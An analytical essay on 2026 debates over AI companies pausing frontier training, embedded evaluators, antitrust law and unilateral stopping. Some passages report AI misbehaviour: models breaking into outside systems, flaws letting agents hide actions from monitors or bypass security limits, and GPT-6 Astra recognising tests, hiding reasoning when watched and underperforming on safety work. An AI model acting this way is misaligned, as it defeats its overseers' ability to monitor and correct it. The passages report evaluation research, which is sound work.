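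In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei argued that a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much about how a dangerous one might behave. Current models can deceive and attack, so researchers can study those faults directly. He believed that an extra year or two before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if developers spent it on alignment. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) points out that he committed Anthropic to admitting outside evaluators, but not to slowing down by itself.

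In his second essay, on 30 November, he announced that Anthropic had slowed down on its own. It had postponed pretraining its next model, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January, and would wait longer if it was not satisfied with its safety work by then. It had also delayed full internal use of one frontier model and stopped releasing new frontier models to the general public until it could detect misuse better.

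Anthropic also announced that it will wait 14 days before using a newly trained frontier model for research on more capable ones. Safety research is exempt, but Anthropic will decide what counts as safety research, and much research on making models reliable also makes them more useful. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) describes the rule as already in force, while CNA's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* and Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* both use the future tense. Anthropic has probably adopted the rule but not yet applied it to a model.

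The pretraining delay was less new than the headlines suggested. Tech Trenches found that Anthropic's share prospectus of 26 October already mentioned a decision to delay pretraining "for more than a month" to protect the model from theft. A false statement in the prospectus would have exposed the company to legal action, which is a reason to believe that it did delay pretraining.

Mathur reports that Anthropic used the time to set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, begin replacing outside software with its own, and check whether new training methods would make models harder to monitor. It had also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Much of this work should protect later models too.

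Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay would use up nearly half of a three-month lead, and between about an eighth and a quarter of the lead over Chinese developers, whom he places six to twelve months behind. But six weeks is only about a ninth of a year, the shorter of the two periods he thought would greatly reduce the risk. Engineers can also keep improving their methods before pretraining starts, so the delay may set the next model back by less than six weeks.

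### What rivals released in the meantime

The companies' release dates give no sign that one developer's delay slowed the others' products.

| Step | What rivals released within three months |
|---|---|
| OpenAI announces its training pause, 18 August | Anthropic: Claude Opus 5.5 (22 September), Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 (9 November). Google: its first Gemini 4 models |
| OpenAI stops training again on 20 September and shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Anthropic: the same three models. Google: four Gemini 4 models by 18 November |
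| Anthropic discloses its pretraining delay, 26 October | OpenAI: GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol (17 November). Google: Gemini 4 Neon (18 November) |

Support for slowing down in principle did not prevent any of this. Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis and xAI head Elon Musk had backed Amodei's September essay, according to Alberto. Freedom Bunker reports that in the same month, Logan Kilpatrick of Google said the company was seeing early signs of AI improving itself.

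But release dates are a poor measure of when training began. Companies train models well before selling them, so the models released in November are weak evidence of whether any company started training its next one later than planned. Companies can also keep delays private, so a delay at Google, Meta, xAI or a Chinese developer might never become public. Any effect of Anthropic's November announcement would appear in 2027 at the earliest.

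A delay that closely followed a rival's would still be hard to interpret, because the companies had many other reasons to slow down. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model over concerns* lists disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google, made between July and September, that their models had broken into other organisations' systems. When several companies discover the same weakness in their testing within a few weeks, they may all pause independently to fix it.

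Government pressure is another possible cause. In June the White House used export controls to force Anthropic to take Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline, after learning of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. Both models were still unavailable a week later, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #173*. In August Alabama began investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, and in November California sued the company. A developer might delay a model to avoid more trouble with officials, whatever its rivals were doing.

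Share sales also make the companies' decisions harder to interpret. Anthropic's stock market listing on 19 November, which raised $81 billion, gave it reason both to release new products beforehand and to look responsible. OpenAI, which had postponed its own listing until 2027, released GPT-6.2 Astra two days before Anthropic's (Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026)). WPXI reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of Amodei's second essay. The rise is weak evidence that investors don't punish caution, because a major index provider added the shares to its global indexes on the same day, which forced many funds to buy them.

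The best evidence of reciprocity would be a company slowing down soon after a rival did, with no incident, lawsuit or share sale to explain it. Anthropic's November delay comes closest, since Amodei said no security incident had prompted it, but it was announced eleven days after the listing, in an essay that asked Congress for new laws.

### Embedded evaluators

Admitting outside evaluators was the step that did spread. In September Amodei promised them desks, badges, company computers and the right to publish without Anthropic's editorial control. He modeled this on banking, where government supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee. Altman made a similar pledge for OpenAI the same day.

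Anthropic's arrangement began in October with six people from METR. They have roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, except to customer data, legally privileged material and the design of the models, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Other evaluators have less access. SecureBio, for example, a non-profit that works on biological threats, is reviewing one chapter of an Anthropic risk report and needs approval to publish.

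On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, all of which study AI models. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, Transluce will look for gaps in the company's alignment tests, and Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training. Apollo will investigate whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice.

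The best-documented arrangement at each company differs in several ways:

| | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and Apollo |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Access | About the same as internal risk teams | Selected models, training data and monitoring records |
| Talking to staff | Amodei promised direct access | Freely with approved employees; OpenAI must join the process for others |
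| Publication | No veto; METR can publicly dispute redactions | Two reports; claims that rest on staff conversations need OpenAI's confirmation or independent proof |

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of OpenAI's four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read its internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work and that it expects to deepen the relationships (Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)). Mowshowitz noted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI did not mention Altman's pledge when it presented the agreements as meeting its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that the leading American companies signed in September.

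It is therefore unclear how much of this was a response to Anthropic. OpenAI had begun a trial with METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, on 21 July, more than seven weeks before Amodei's essay. Each group sent one researcher, who worked under escort on computers that never left the building. They found a flaw that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors, and a second that could have let its coding agents bypass security limits. OpenAI received a 61-page report and the public got a broad summary, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI said it had patched the flaws in its production safeguards, but the two groups had not checked the fixes.

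Anthropic's example may have helped turn a three-week trial into longer and more open work, but it cannot explain why OpenAI first gave evaluators access.

### Why evaluators spread more easily than delays

Unlike a delay, an evaluator at Anthropic gives OpenAI no head start. OpenAI therefore gains almost nothing by refusing evaluators, apart from any customers or recruits who dislike outside scrutiny. Companies and the Trump administration, which opposes slowing AI down, have promoted evaluators as a way to make AI safer without delaying it.

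The main drawback is the danger of leaks, since evaluators may learn how a company trains its models and later work for a competitor. Anthropic and OpenAI both tried to keep considerable control over publication for this reason. The facts they most want to protect are often the ones an evaluator needs to judge a risk.

A rival can also claim to have matched a promise of embedded evaluators while doing less, because "employee-like access" can mean anything from a desk and a badge to a list of approved interviews. Delays are easier to compare, since a company that postpones training by two weeks has plainly not matched one that postpones it by six. The vagueness about access probably helped the use of embedded evaluators spread, but it also makes the number of companies that have them a weak guide to how closely those companies are being watched.

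Evaluators could still make delays easier for rivals to match, as Fudenberg and Koh's model suggests. Amodei called evaluators the key to verifying any promise about pace. METR has already used internal data and staff interviews to estimate that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. Evaluators with similar access could confirm when a training run began and whether it was smaller than planned. They could not stop the run, and their reports would help only if published before rivals had to decide what to do.

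### What antitrust law allows

Under US law, a company may delay its own model for almost any reason, but agreeing with a competitor to do so is legally risky. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. If competitors make a bare agreement to limit what they produce, courts usually condemn it without weighing its benefits.

Good intentions are a weak defence in antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from competing on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous buildings, but the Court held that competitors cannot defend an agreement by claiming that competition itself is harmful. AI companies that agreed to slow down because racing is dangerous would be making a similar argument. The government also sued the main American carmakers in 1969 for conspiring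 to hold back pollution-control technology, and they settled.

Consumers have sued over an alleged agreement among AI companies to slow down. Such a lawsuit must allege more than similar behaviour. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court rejected a consumer lawsuit against telephone companies because it alleged little more than that they had behaved alike. The AI companies' public statements of support for one another could help plaintiffs argue that there was an agreement. Their release dates are evidence against one, since each kept launching products while another was holding back. If rivals had matched each other's delays closely, the risk of catastrophe might have been lower, but the companies would have found it harder to deny having made a deal.

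*Coordinated Pausing*, a proposal that predates the events of 2026, describes a five-step scheme. Developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses the relevant work. Other developers learn of the result and pause related work too. They then analyse the danger and add precautions, and resume only when they meet certain safety thresholds. In one version, the scheme is voluntary and depends on public pressure.

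In August, OpenAI did something like the first half of this scheme when it announced that Astra might be dangerous and paused some work. Its rivals learned of the warning but had no duty to pause. If each had decided separately to do so, they would have faced little antitrust risk. A binding promise to pause whenever a competitor's model failed a test would be much riskier, because it would be an agreement to hold back products.

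Companies can more safely ask the government together for a law, or develop joint technical safety standards, provided the standards aren't a cover for limiting competition. They can also ask the Justice Department whether it would object to a plan, but even if it wouldn't, customers could still sue and, if they won, collect three times their losses. Amodei therefore wants the US government to grant an antitrust exemption. A law requiring every large developer to wait would go further, since developers wouldn't need an agreement with each other.

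### Whether slowing down protects the leaders

Agreements to slow down are suspect under antitrust law partly because the leading companies could benefit from them. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, raised this objection to Amodei's second essay. According to Freedom Bunker, he argued that rules for companies with large legal teams would let the leaders write them and shut others out. He added that Amodei had written pages about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the officials who would control it.

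The objection is weak when a company delays its own model. Anthropic's six-week delay, for example, gave Google and OpenAI a chance to catch up or move further ahead. The objection is much stronger against a common limit, because if every leading company waits the same number of weeks, each keeps its place and none has to spend as much to defend it. Amodei's first essay gives critics some support. He wrote that coordinated pacing would allow time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States’ lead in AI".

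One response is to exempt smaller companies, as Anthropic's proposed federal law would, so that they could catch up while the leaders waited. But a growing company would come under the rules just as it became a serious competitor, and it would have less money to comply than the established companies. Whether that disadvantage is worth accepting depends on how dangerous another careless developer at the frontier would be.

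A company that stops selling its best models but keeps using them internally creates a different problem, because it gains an advantage over everyone outside. In August Altman argued against keeping powerful models "to a chosen few", although OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to selected customers first. Anthropic's 14-day wait and its delay in using one model internally reduce this advantage a little.

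Critics also doubt that Anthropic is slowing down overall. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* relays a list by Nathan Calvin, who had criticised the company's draft federal bill. The list includes deals for $500 billion of computing power, a team designing Anthropic's own chips, and heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research. Amodei responded with a list of the company's costly choices, such as delaying Mythos and refusing to sell to Chinese companies. The two lists are compatible, because a company can delay one model by several weeks while investing heavily to make its later models arrive sooner.

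### Four-risk account

The table covers a delay of a few weeks or months that a company spends on safety work it would otherwise have skipped. "Rivals follow" means every other frontier developer, including those in China, delays its training for a similar time and spends it the same way.

| Risk | If rivals follow | If rivals do not follow |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Falls, because every leading developer trains its next model with better security and monitoring | Probably falls slightly, because the company's own systems are safer and a short delay seldom decides who leads; not settled if a much less careful rival is close behind |
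| Misuse | Falls slightly, because developers improve their safeguards before releasing stronger models | Changes little, because rivals go on selling models of similar ability |
| Concentration of power | Changes little after one short delay; probably rises if repeated delays become a fixed limit that preserves the leaders' positions | Changes little, because the company gives up ground to several strong competitors |
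| War between states | Changes little, because the gap between countries stays about the same | Changes little, because other companies in the same country carry on and the delay uses up only part of the national lead |

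## The proposal that a safety-minded company should stop outright

Delays of a few weeks did not satisfy critics who think that advanced AI may kill everyone, and some of them want the companies to stop altogether. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years of work on pretraining there and at OpenAI, and accused the industry of "gambling with our lives". Current Anthropic researchers publicly echoed parts of his warning, according to Sharma and Monalisa, in *Are Tech Companies Gambling With Human Safety in the Race for AI?*

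Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, answered such calls that autumn in *Against SURA* ("Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness"). Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Alexander's definition of SURA, which has three parts, each about an actor that is "alignment-pilled", meaning convinced that alignment is a serious and unsolved problem.

- Such a company must stop, whether or not it expects the race to continue without it.
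- Such an employee of an AI company should quit, even from a job in alignment, and even if the employer seems morally better than its competitors.
- Such a country should ban or heavily restrict AI progress, even if it expects other countries to carry on.

Alexander complains that this leaves "no plan for what happens if race dynamics continue anyway". The three demands carry very different risks. A resignation takes one researcher away from a company, while an American ban would take most of the leading developers out of the race at once.

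### Plan A and Plan C

Alexander wants AI development to pause if everyone pauses, which he calls Plan A. He defended this idea earlier in Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a dialogue in which a supporter proposes a pause that also binds China, while an opponent keeps attacking a unilateral pause. The supporter adds that people could keep using existing chatbots, because only the training of new models would stop.

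Researchers have proposed ways to carry out Plan A, but no government backs it. *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, in Nautilus, reports that the United States and China have both refused to slow AI through regulation. More than two dozen researchers proposed a "hardwired" pause in October, and Nautilus interviewed two of them. For perhaps ten years, chipmakers would stop producing chips that can train new frontier models and would make chips that can only run existing ones. The idea is more feasible than it sounds because a few companies dominate the supply chain for such chips, but governments would still have to impose it.

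Plan C is for the case where there is no global pause. As Vitalik Buterin (2026) describes it in *Contra Scott on SURA*, companies convinced that alignment matters first race to widen their lead over the others. When AI is about to become dangerously superintelligent, they agree on a pause among themselves. They then put all their effort into making one system safe, and release it at the last moment before a less careful company catches up.

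Alexander's case against SURA, as Mowshowitz summarises it, runs roughly as follows:

1. A global pause would be best, but it will probably not happen, so many of the futures that turn out well are ones in which Plan C works.
2. Plan C works better when the companies in front, and the people in them, take alignment seriously.
3. If everyone who takes alignment seriously stops or quits, those who remain in front will be the ones who do not.
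4. Unilateral stopping therefore badly damages Plan C.
5. It does not make Plan A more likely, and may make it less so.
6. People who want to lower the risk should therefore campaign for Plan A and prepare for Plan C, and should not demand that careful actors stop alone.

Mowshowitz considers the first premise Alexander's best point and accepts it. He also accepts the fourth for a case in which every careful person and company obeys SURA to the letter. But nobody makes that choice for all of them. One researcher decides whether to resign, or one group decides what to campaign for, and Mowshowitz thinks it unclear whether a little more SURA would help or harm Plan C, though he expects the reasonable forms to help. He rejects the fifth premise outright and denies Alexander's claim that SURA had become the consensus among people worried about AI.

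Mowshowitz points out a gap in the sixth step. Pursuing both plans may be right for the world as a whole but not for each person. Some members of a movement can work inside companies while others denounce those companies.

### What would happen if Anthropic stopped alone

The effect of stopping depends largely on how easily other companies could replace the one that stops. Anthropic would be easy to replace as a supplier of powerful models. When Anthropic listed its shares in November, OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra had already matched Claude Fable 5.2 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests, and trailed it by three points on another index (Mowshowitz's *AI #195*). If Anthropic stopped, customers who wanted the next improvement would go to OpenAI or Google, and the frontier would probably advance only slightly later than it otherwise would.

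If Anthropic really is more cautious than its rivals, that caution would be harder to replace. Its influence over them depends partly on competing with them for staff and customers. Mowshowitz relays a list of complaints by Nathan Calvin that includes an Anthropic comment that "you can't do safety from second place". Yet he reads Amodei's November essay as admitting that a company can set an example from second place, or from a shared first. If so, Anthropic would lose less influence by giving up some of its lead than the comment implies. It would lose more if it gave up frontier work permanently, because rivals do not compete for recruits with a company that no longer trains models.

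An older argument against pausing early is that a leading company can use its lead only once, and a month of extra safety work is worth more when researchers have the dangerous system to study. On this view, a company that stops early wastes time it will badly need later, and once its rivals catch up, no company has enough of a lead to stop.

The argument for saving a pause for later weakens as the dangerous period approaches. After METR's report on how fast AI research was accelerating, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo moved his main scenario for an explosion in AI capabilities to 2027, and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano spoke of a material risk of an AI takeover within six to twelve months. Mowshowitz reports both views in *AI #194* and thinks that many people revised their forecasts too far. But anyone who shares Christiano's view has little reason to delay a pause.

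When several companies are racing, stopping one can also lower the danger directly, as it did in Gan's model of three equally careful companies. Alexander's argument therefore holds only if the company that stops is considerably safer than the rivals that keep racing.

### A pause that ends if nobody follows

Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, thinks Alexander chose the weakest version of the idea. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026), he proposes that a frontier developer announce a halt to all its frontier training runs, and perhaps to smaller capability experiments. The developer would resume training if others did not pause in response.

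The company would keep its staff and move them to alignment work and to products built on existing models. This addresses part of the worry about replaceability, since dismissed researchers would take their skills to rivals. The products would also keep revenue coming in. The company could define the pause to suit its own teams and projects, which is much easier than negotiating one definition for a whole industry. It could then work with other companies and countries to make the definition stricter.

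The two-firm example shows why the threat to resume matters. The rival preferred racing alone, worth 52, to matching the stop, worth 45, but it gets the 52 only if the first firm stays stopped. If the first firm restarts soon, the rival's head start is short and it can expect little more than the 30 it would get from an ordinary race, so matching becomes the better choice. Under SURA, the company never resumes, so it gives up this threat and lets its rivals race unopposed.

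Alexander might answer that a company could promise to pause if the others do, and risk nothing. Irving denies that companies would find this easier than stopping outright. Irving argues that such a promise obliges a company to act on ambiguous evidence about what its rivals are doing and how they would respond, and that companies seldom act on such evidence. Tech Trenches calls an earlier Anthropic pledge to slow down if every rival did "a pledge that never has to be kept", because one rival will never slow down.

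Irving's plan has the same difficulty. The company must still decide whether a rival that has halved its training counts as following it, or whether one that has announced a pause is really observing it. While people argue over this, at least one company stays stopped, whereas under a promise to join a pause everyone would keep training. Irving's plan is therefore better for safety but worse for the company, whose managers would feel growing pressure to declare the experiment a failure.

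### Whether a stop would spread

Leaders of other companies have made encouraging but conditional statements. At Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every other company and country would pause. "I think so," he replied, adding that coordination was hard. Shapira, in *Special Report*, pairs this with a tweet by roon, the pseudonym of an OpenAI employee, who said he would likely press a magic button for a coordinated global slowdown. Sébastien Krier, who leads frontier policy development at Google DeepMind, answered the tweet with a hostile meme, so it is unclear how many of Hassabis's colleagues there share his view.

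One company's stop would not meet Hassabis's condition. If each of six developers will pause only when the other five do, one that stopped anyway would bring the others closer to their condition but would not get any of them to pause. Its stop would have more effect on a rival with a weaker condition, such as one willing to pause once two others had.

Earlier in the autumn, rivals released models on schedule while OpenAI and Anthropic held theirs back, which offers little encouragement. But those delays were short and had practical aims. A company would send a much stronger message if it halted all frontier training and said it feared for human survival, and no frontier developer has tried this. Karnofsky's prediction that outsiders would regard a long pause as a false alarm is also untested.

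In *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, Rodriguez (2026) reports that two-thirds of Americans think AI is moving too fast. A dramatic stop might therefore affect rivals mostly through politicians, who would have to explain why they let other companies continue work that one company considered too dangerous.

### Quitting in public

The second part of SURA asks individuals to act. Resignation is the smallest unilateral step in the dispute and the only one with a recent record.

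The effect of a resignation depends on the job. A company that loses a pretraining researcher such as Coxon will hire another, perhaps a slightly worse one, so the direct effect on its speed is small. When an alignment researcher leaves, the company may not replace them with someone equally worried about AI risk. If many such people leave, managers hear fewer objections from colleagues they respect, which is the harm Alexander fears.

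The case for quitting rests on its effect on everyone else. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies is a real job now*, Wiblin argues that objections from staff, sometimes including public resignations, have achieved a remarkable amount for the effort involved. He says many people inside the companies want to do the right thing, and the companies fear that employees will conclude they are working for the villains, which would make it harder to keep and recruit talent. He adds that governments will often act too late. If he is right, a resignation can improve Plan C as well as Plan A, because an employer that fears losing more people has a reason to spend more on safety.

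Alarm did spread after Coxon left. In October, Mowshowitz's *AI #189* described a continuing "preference cascade", in which people who see others speak up become willing to say what they already thought. David Robinson's resignation and a day of testimony in New York City added to it within a few days. In the same period, OpenAI fired three safety employees, and opponents of the movement were attacking anyone connected with AI safety. Coxon later pledged to donate his equity, which makes his motives harder to question.

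It is much less certain that the resignations slowed anything. Amodei published his first call for slower progress within days of Coxon's departure, but the summer's break-ins are an equally good explanation for the essay. The evidence for Mowshowitz's claim that quitting raises alarm is stronger than the evidence for any estimate of how much that alarm improves safety.

The record also does not show that quitting works better than objecting from inside. Wiblin wants both, and staff who stay can see what the company does next. A researcher who mainly makes models stronger and can explain the danger well in public gives up little by leaving. Alexander's objection is much stronger for an alignment researcher with real influence over a model's release.

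### When a whole country stops

The stakes are higher in the third part of SURA, because if the United States stopped its companies and China's carried on, no American developer would be left to keep the national lead. Habryka tells Alexander that a government should be willing to risk war to prevent a foreign laboratory from building superintelligence. Alexander answers that the question arises only in the small fraction of futures in which the American government has become convinced that alignment is a serious problem and China's has not.

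Anton Leicht, a policy writer, expects any pause that politicians pass to be a "second best" one that is worse than nothing, according to *contra leicht on ai pauses*, a reply that disputes much of his case. He thinks it would be unilateral, and that it would lack necessary parts such as export controls because its supporters would care about things other than catastrophe. His prediction applies to campaigners as much as to governments, since people who demand a stop do not control what form it takes.

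Others in the older debate argue that an American pause would help even if no other country joined, because it would slow development worldwide. This is plausible to the extent that developers elsewhere learn by copying American models, since they would have less to copy. But they would eventually have to make advances on their own, and might then take the lead.

Katja Grace, who has run large surveys of AI researchers, argues in *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026) that her colleagues worry far too much about stopping AI too thoroughly. She thinks regulating too much would do tiny harm compared with regulating too little. She compares the fear that a stop might last forever to that of a person on fire who refuses water in case they can never get warm again. Her argument is strong for a global pause, where the main drawback is delay. It is weaker for a country stopping alone,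 because opponents of that fear the country would be overtaken by someone more reckless.

### What a lead of months can buy

Plan C assumes that the careful companies can use a lead to make AI safer. Alexander told Habryka that a "really good Plan C+", an especially well-executed version, has at least a 90% chance of working. He puts the overall chance of an AI catastrophe at 25%, and reasoned that the risk should be a little less than half that in such a world because it would be much better than the one he expects.

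Habryka called it "extremely wild" to think that one side could solve alignment with an expected lead of six to twelve months. Even twelve months is only the low end of the one to two years that Amodei thinks could greatly reduce the risk, and the lead over other American companies is much shorter. The careful companies would have more time if all the leading American developers joined the pause in Buterin's second step, but Plan C would then depend on the kind of agreement that its supporters say is too unlikely to rely on.

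Months of extra time might achieve more if AI systems did most of the alignment research themselves. Mowshowitz agrees with Alexander that success would involve developers using a series of temporary fixes until the models can take over the work and improve their own alignment. He thinks this is possible, but he sees several points at which it could fail so badly that a 90% chance of catastrophe would be a reasonable estimate. The method may not work even if it is carried out well, and he doubts that the companies are competent enough to do so. Eliezer Yudkowsky's older view is that alignment has to be done very precisely on the first attempt, in which case models asked to do the research would miss something essential.

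Mowshowitz also takes Alexander to believe that models inherit some human virtue by learning to imitate people, and calls this at best highly misleading.

Recent models offer some evidence, mostly discouraging. Rodriguez reports that GPT-6 Astra recognized tests about half the time and wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. Both findings make it harder for a company to tell whether its fixes are working, which it must be able to do to use a lead well. Astra also underperformed on safety research tasks, according to *AI #194*. None of this rules out better tests or better automated researchers next year, but Alexander's 90% is for a future in which those problems have largely gone away.

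Even if the technical work succeeds, it would not settle who controls the resulting AI. Mowshowitz argues in *Being Against Handoverism* that the companies have no good answer. Most people reject handing decisions to an aligned AI, and he knows of no stable alternative except not building superintelligence. The researcher Boaz Barak would use AI monitoring to keep humans in charge, but that requires a cap on the rate of progress, and he does not know how to set one. Plan C can therefore lower the risk of losing control while raising the risk that one company gains power over everyone else.

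### Whether taking part is wrong in itself

Some of Alexander's opponents would reject Plan C even if it had good odds. Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, says in Shapira's *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom “Enablers” Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*, "You don't get to be serious about safety and work at Anthropic." Mowshowitz calls building something that might kill everyone "deontologically evil", meaning it breaks a moral rule regardless of the results. He is not a deontologist, and he allows that one might sometimes have to do it anyway, but he rejects the excuse that somebody else would otherwise do it.

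Buterin objects to the rule that Plan C follows. He starts from the golden rule and Kant's demand that people act on principles they could want everyone to adopt. He finds the same idea in Alexander's older essays, which praised "asymmetric weapons", such as logical argument, that work better for people who are right. Violence works equally well for both sides. Racing to build powerful AI because one trusts oneself with it is like violence in this respect, since any company or country can reason that way, and if five developers each believe they are the careful one, all five race. Buterin, who says he has only medium confidence in his views, argues that Alexander's gentle version and the openly nationalist one are effectively the same plan.

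Alexander replied that he preferred win-win bargains, first a pause by everyone and, failing that, a pause among the companies most committed to alignment. If both fail, he does not see why the better side should surrender. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes his comparisons. He supports the Democrats as the lesser evil, although he thinks American party politics is vicious. He would not ask Ukraine to lay down its arms on the grounds that war is evil, or ask a country to scrap its nuclear weapons while its enemies keep theirs. He dislikes Twitter but stays because bad people would otherwise dominate it.

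Ben Pace answers with three comparisons of his own. In the first, drug cartels plan to overthrow the government of Mexico, and a group of citizens arms itself to do so first, promising to restore democracy afterwards. Pace asks whether the government should reward the citizens or arrest them too. In the second, a country threatens the world with enough nuclear weapons to end all human life so that a worse country cannot do so first. In the third, reformers build a social network as deadly as the one they want to replace, intending to make it safe once everybody has joined.

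The two sets of examples differ in how much danger the better side's own weapons pose. Ukraine's army does not endanger humanity by existing, and a nuclear arsenal can deter an enemy without anyone firing it. In Pace's cases, the protective weapon may itself kill everyone. Which set fits AI depends on how likely a careful company is to lose control of its own system, so the moral dispute is partly a dispute about alignment. Pace's first two examples also put the reader in the position of a government that can stop both sides, while a company that can stop only itself has a harder choice.

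Buterin's test does not clearly favour SURA either. The rule "stop, whatever others do" would end the race if everybody followed it, but it works only in that case, so it is a poor guide for an actor whose rivals will not stop. Irving's pause, in which one actor stops first and stays stopped as long as the others do too, comes closer to a rule that all sides could want.

### The break-even test

Alexander's figures supply some of the inputs to the break-even formula. His 25% can serve as the risk if the careful company carries on, and his 10% as the risk if its work leads to a really good Plan C. The chance that carrying on leads to such a plan is missing, so this example uses an invented figure of one in four. The risk in the other futures must then be 30%, because a quarter of 10% plus three-quarters of 30% is 25%. If a lone stop removes any chance of a good Plan C, it raises the risk from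 25% to 30%.

Suppose also that the risk would be 5% if everyone stopped. The company should then stop if the chance that the others follow is above 5/(5 + 20), or 20%. The table varies the assumptions. Its last row uses the 90% figure that Mowshowitz considers reasonable, with invented figures for a stop by the company alone and a stop by everyone.

| Assumption | Risk if the company carries on | If it stops and nobody follows | If everyone follows | Break-even chance |
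|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-in-ten chance of a really good Plan C | 25% | 27% | 5% | 8% |
| One-in-four chance | 25% | 30% | 5% | 20% |
| One-in-two chance | 25% | 40% | 5% | 43% |
| One-in-four chance, but the pause ends if nobody follows | 25% | 26% | 5% | 5% |
| Alignment is very hard | 90% | 91% | 50% | 2% |

The fourth row shows Irving's plan, assuming that a failed pause cuts the chance of a good Plan C from 25% to 20%. Someone who accepts all of Alexander's figures could therefore reject SURA and still support a conditional pause that had a one-in-ten chance of spreading. Rivals did not visibly slow down in the autumn, so even a 5% chance of spreading may be too much to hope for, but it is a far easier target than 20%.

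The break-even chance depends most on how much safety the careful company would add by staying in the race. It ranges from 8% to 43% across the first three rows as that estimate changes, and the estimate combines the disputes over replaceability, lead and alignment. If a really good Plan C left a risk of 20% instead of 10%, the figure in the second row would fall from 20% to 8%. Doubts about the global pause matter less. If the pause left a risk of 15% instead of 5%, the same figure would rise to 33%. Someone who thinks the company adds no safety should want it to stop even if the chance that others will follow is tiny.

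Researchers could narrow this disagreement. Evaluators working inside AI companies could compare unreleased models to measure how far ahead the leader is, and could report how much of its computing goes to alignment. Blind trials could show whether AI systems find faults that researchers have planted in other models. If the leader is only weeks ahead, or its automated alignment research keeps missing such faults, the case for staying in the race is much weaker. Whether others would also stop is harder to study from outside. The most direct test would be a conditional pause, with evaluators watching when rivals start their next training runs.

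No such result will change the minds of people who believe that taking part is wrong whatever the outcome. They can use the calculation only to estimate what harm might follow from acting on that principle.

### Four-risk account

The table covers a safety-minded company that stops training stronger models and does not resume even if nobody joins it. "Rivals follow" means every other frontier developer, including those in China, stops too.

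| Risk | If rivals follow | If rivals do not follow |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Falls, because nobody trains more capable systems while the stop lasts | Not settled: one racer fewer lowers the risk, but it rises if the company would have used its lead for alignment work that others will not do |
| Misuse | Falls, because models stop gaining new abilities that attackers could use, although existing models remain | Changes little, because rivals offer models of similar ability |
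| Concentration of power | Probably falls, because no company reaches the decisive position that Plan C would give it | Probably rises, because fewer companies compete for that position |
| War between states | Probably falls, because neither government has to fear a sudden breakthrough by the other | Changes little while other companies in the same country keep the lead |

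## Securing, restricting or publishing a powerful model

A company that stops training still has to decide who can use the models it has already built. It can guard a model's weights against theft, give access only to chosen customers, or publish the weights for anyone to download. Publishing the weights spreads power more widely than tight control does, but it also allows more misuse. The effect of each choice also depends on rivals, since withholding a capability no longer prevents its misuse once another developer publishes a model that has it.

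### What a thief would gain

A model's weights are the numbers that training produces. Anyone who steals a copy of them can run the model on their own chips without paying to train it. The developer's classifiers, usage logs and account bans work only on the developer's servers, so they do not apply to the copy. The thief can also train the copy further, remove its refusals and pass it on.

A large model's weights can fit on a pocket-sized drive. GLM-5.3 Flash, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, has 320 billion parameters, which take up 320 gigabytes at one byte each. A thief could copy them in about nine hours at ten megabytes a second. If the developer limited outgoing traffic to a hundredth of that speed, copying would take 37 days, and staff would have much longer to notice. Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards include a limit of this kind. Such a limit would also hinder a model that tried to copy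 itself to other computers, so weight security lowers the risk of both misuse and losing control of a model.

A competitor can catch up without obtaining a model's weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) lists 44 ways to steal the know-how behind a model, and a person can pass on some of that know-how in a brief conversation. A competitor can also use distillation, which is training one model on the outputs of another. Even perfect weight security would therefore slow competitors but not stop them.

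### How secure the weights are

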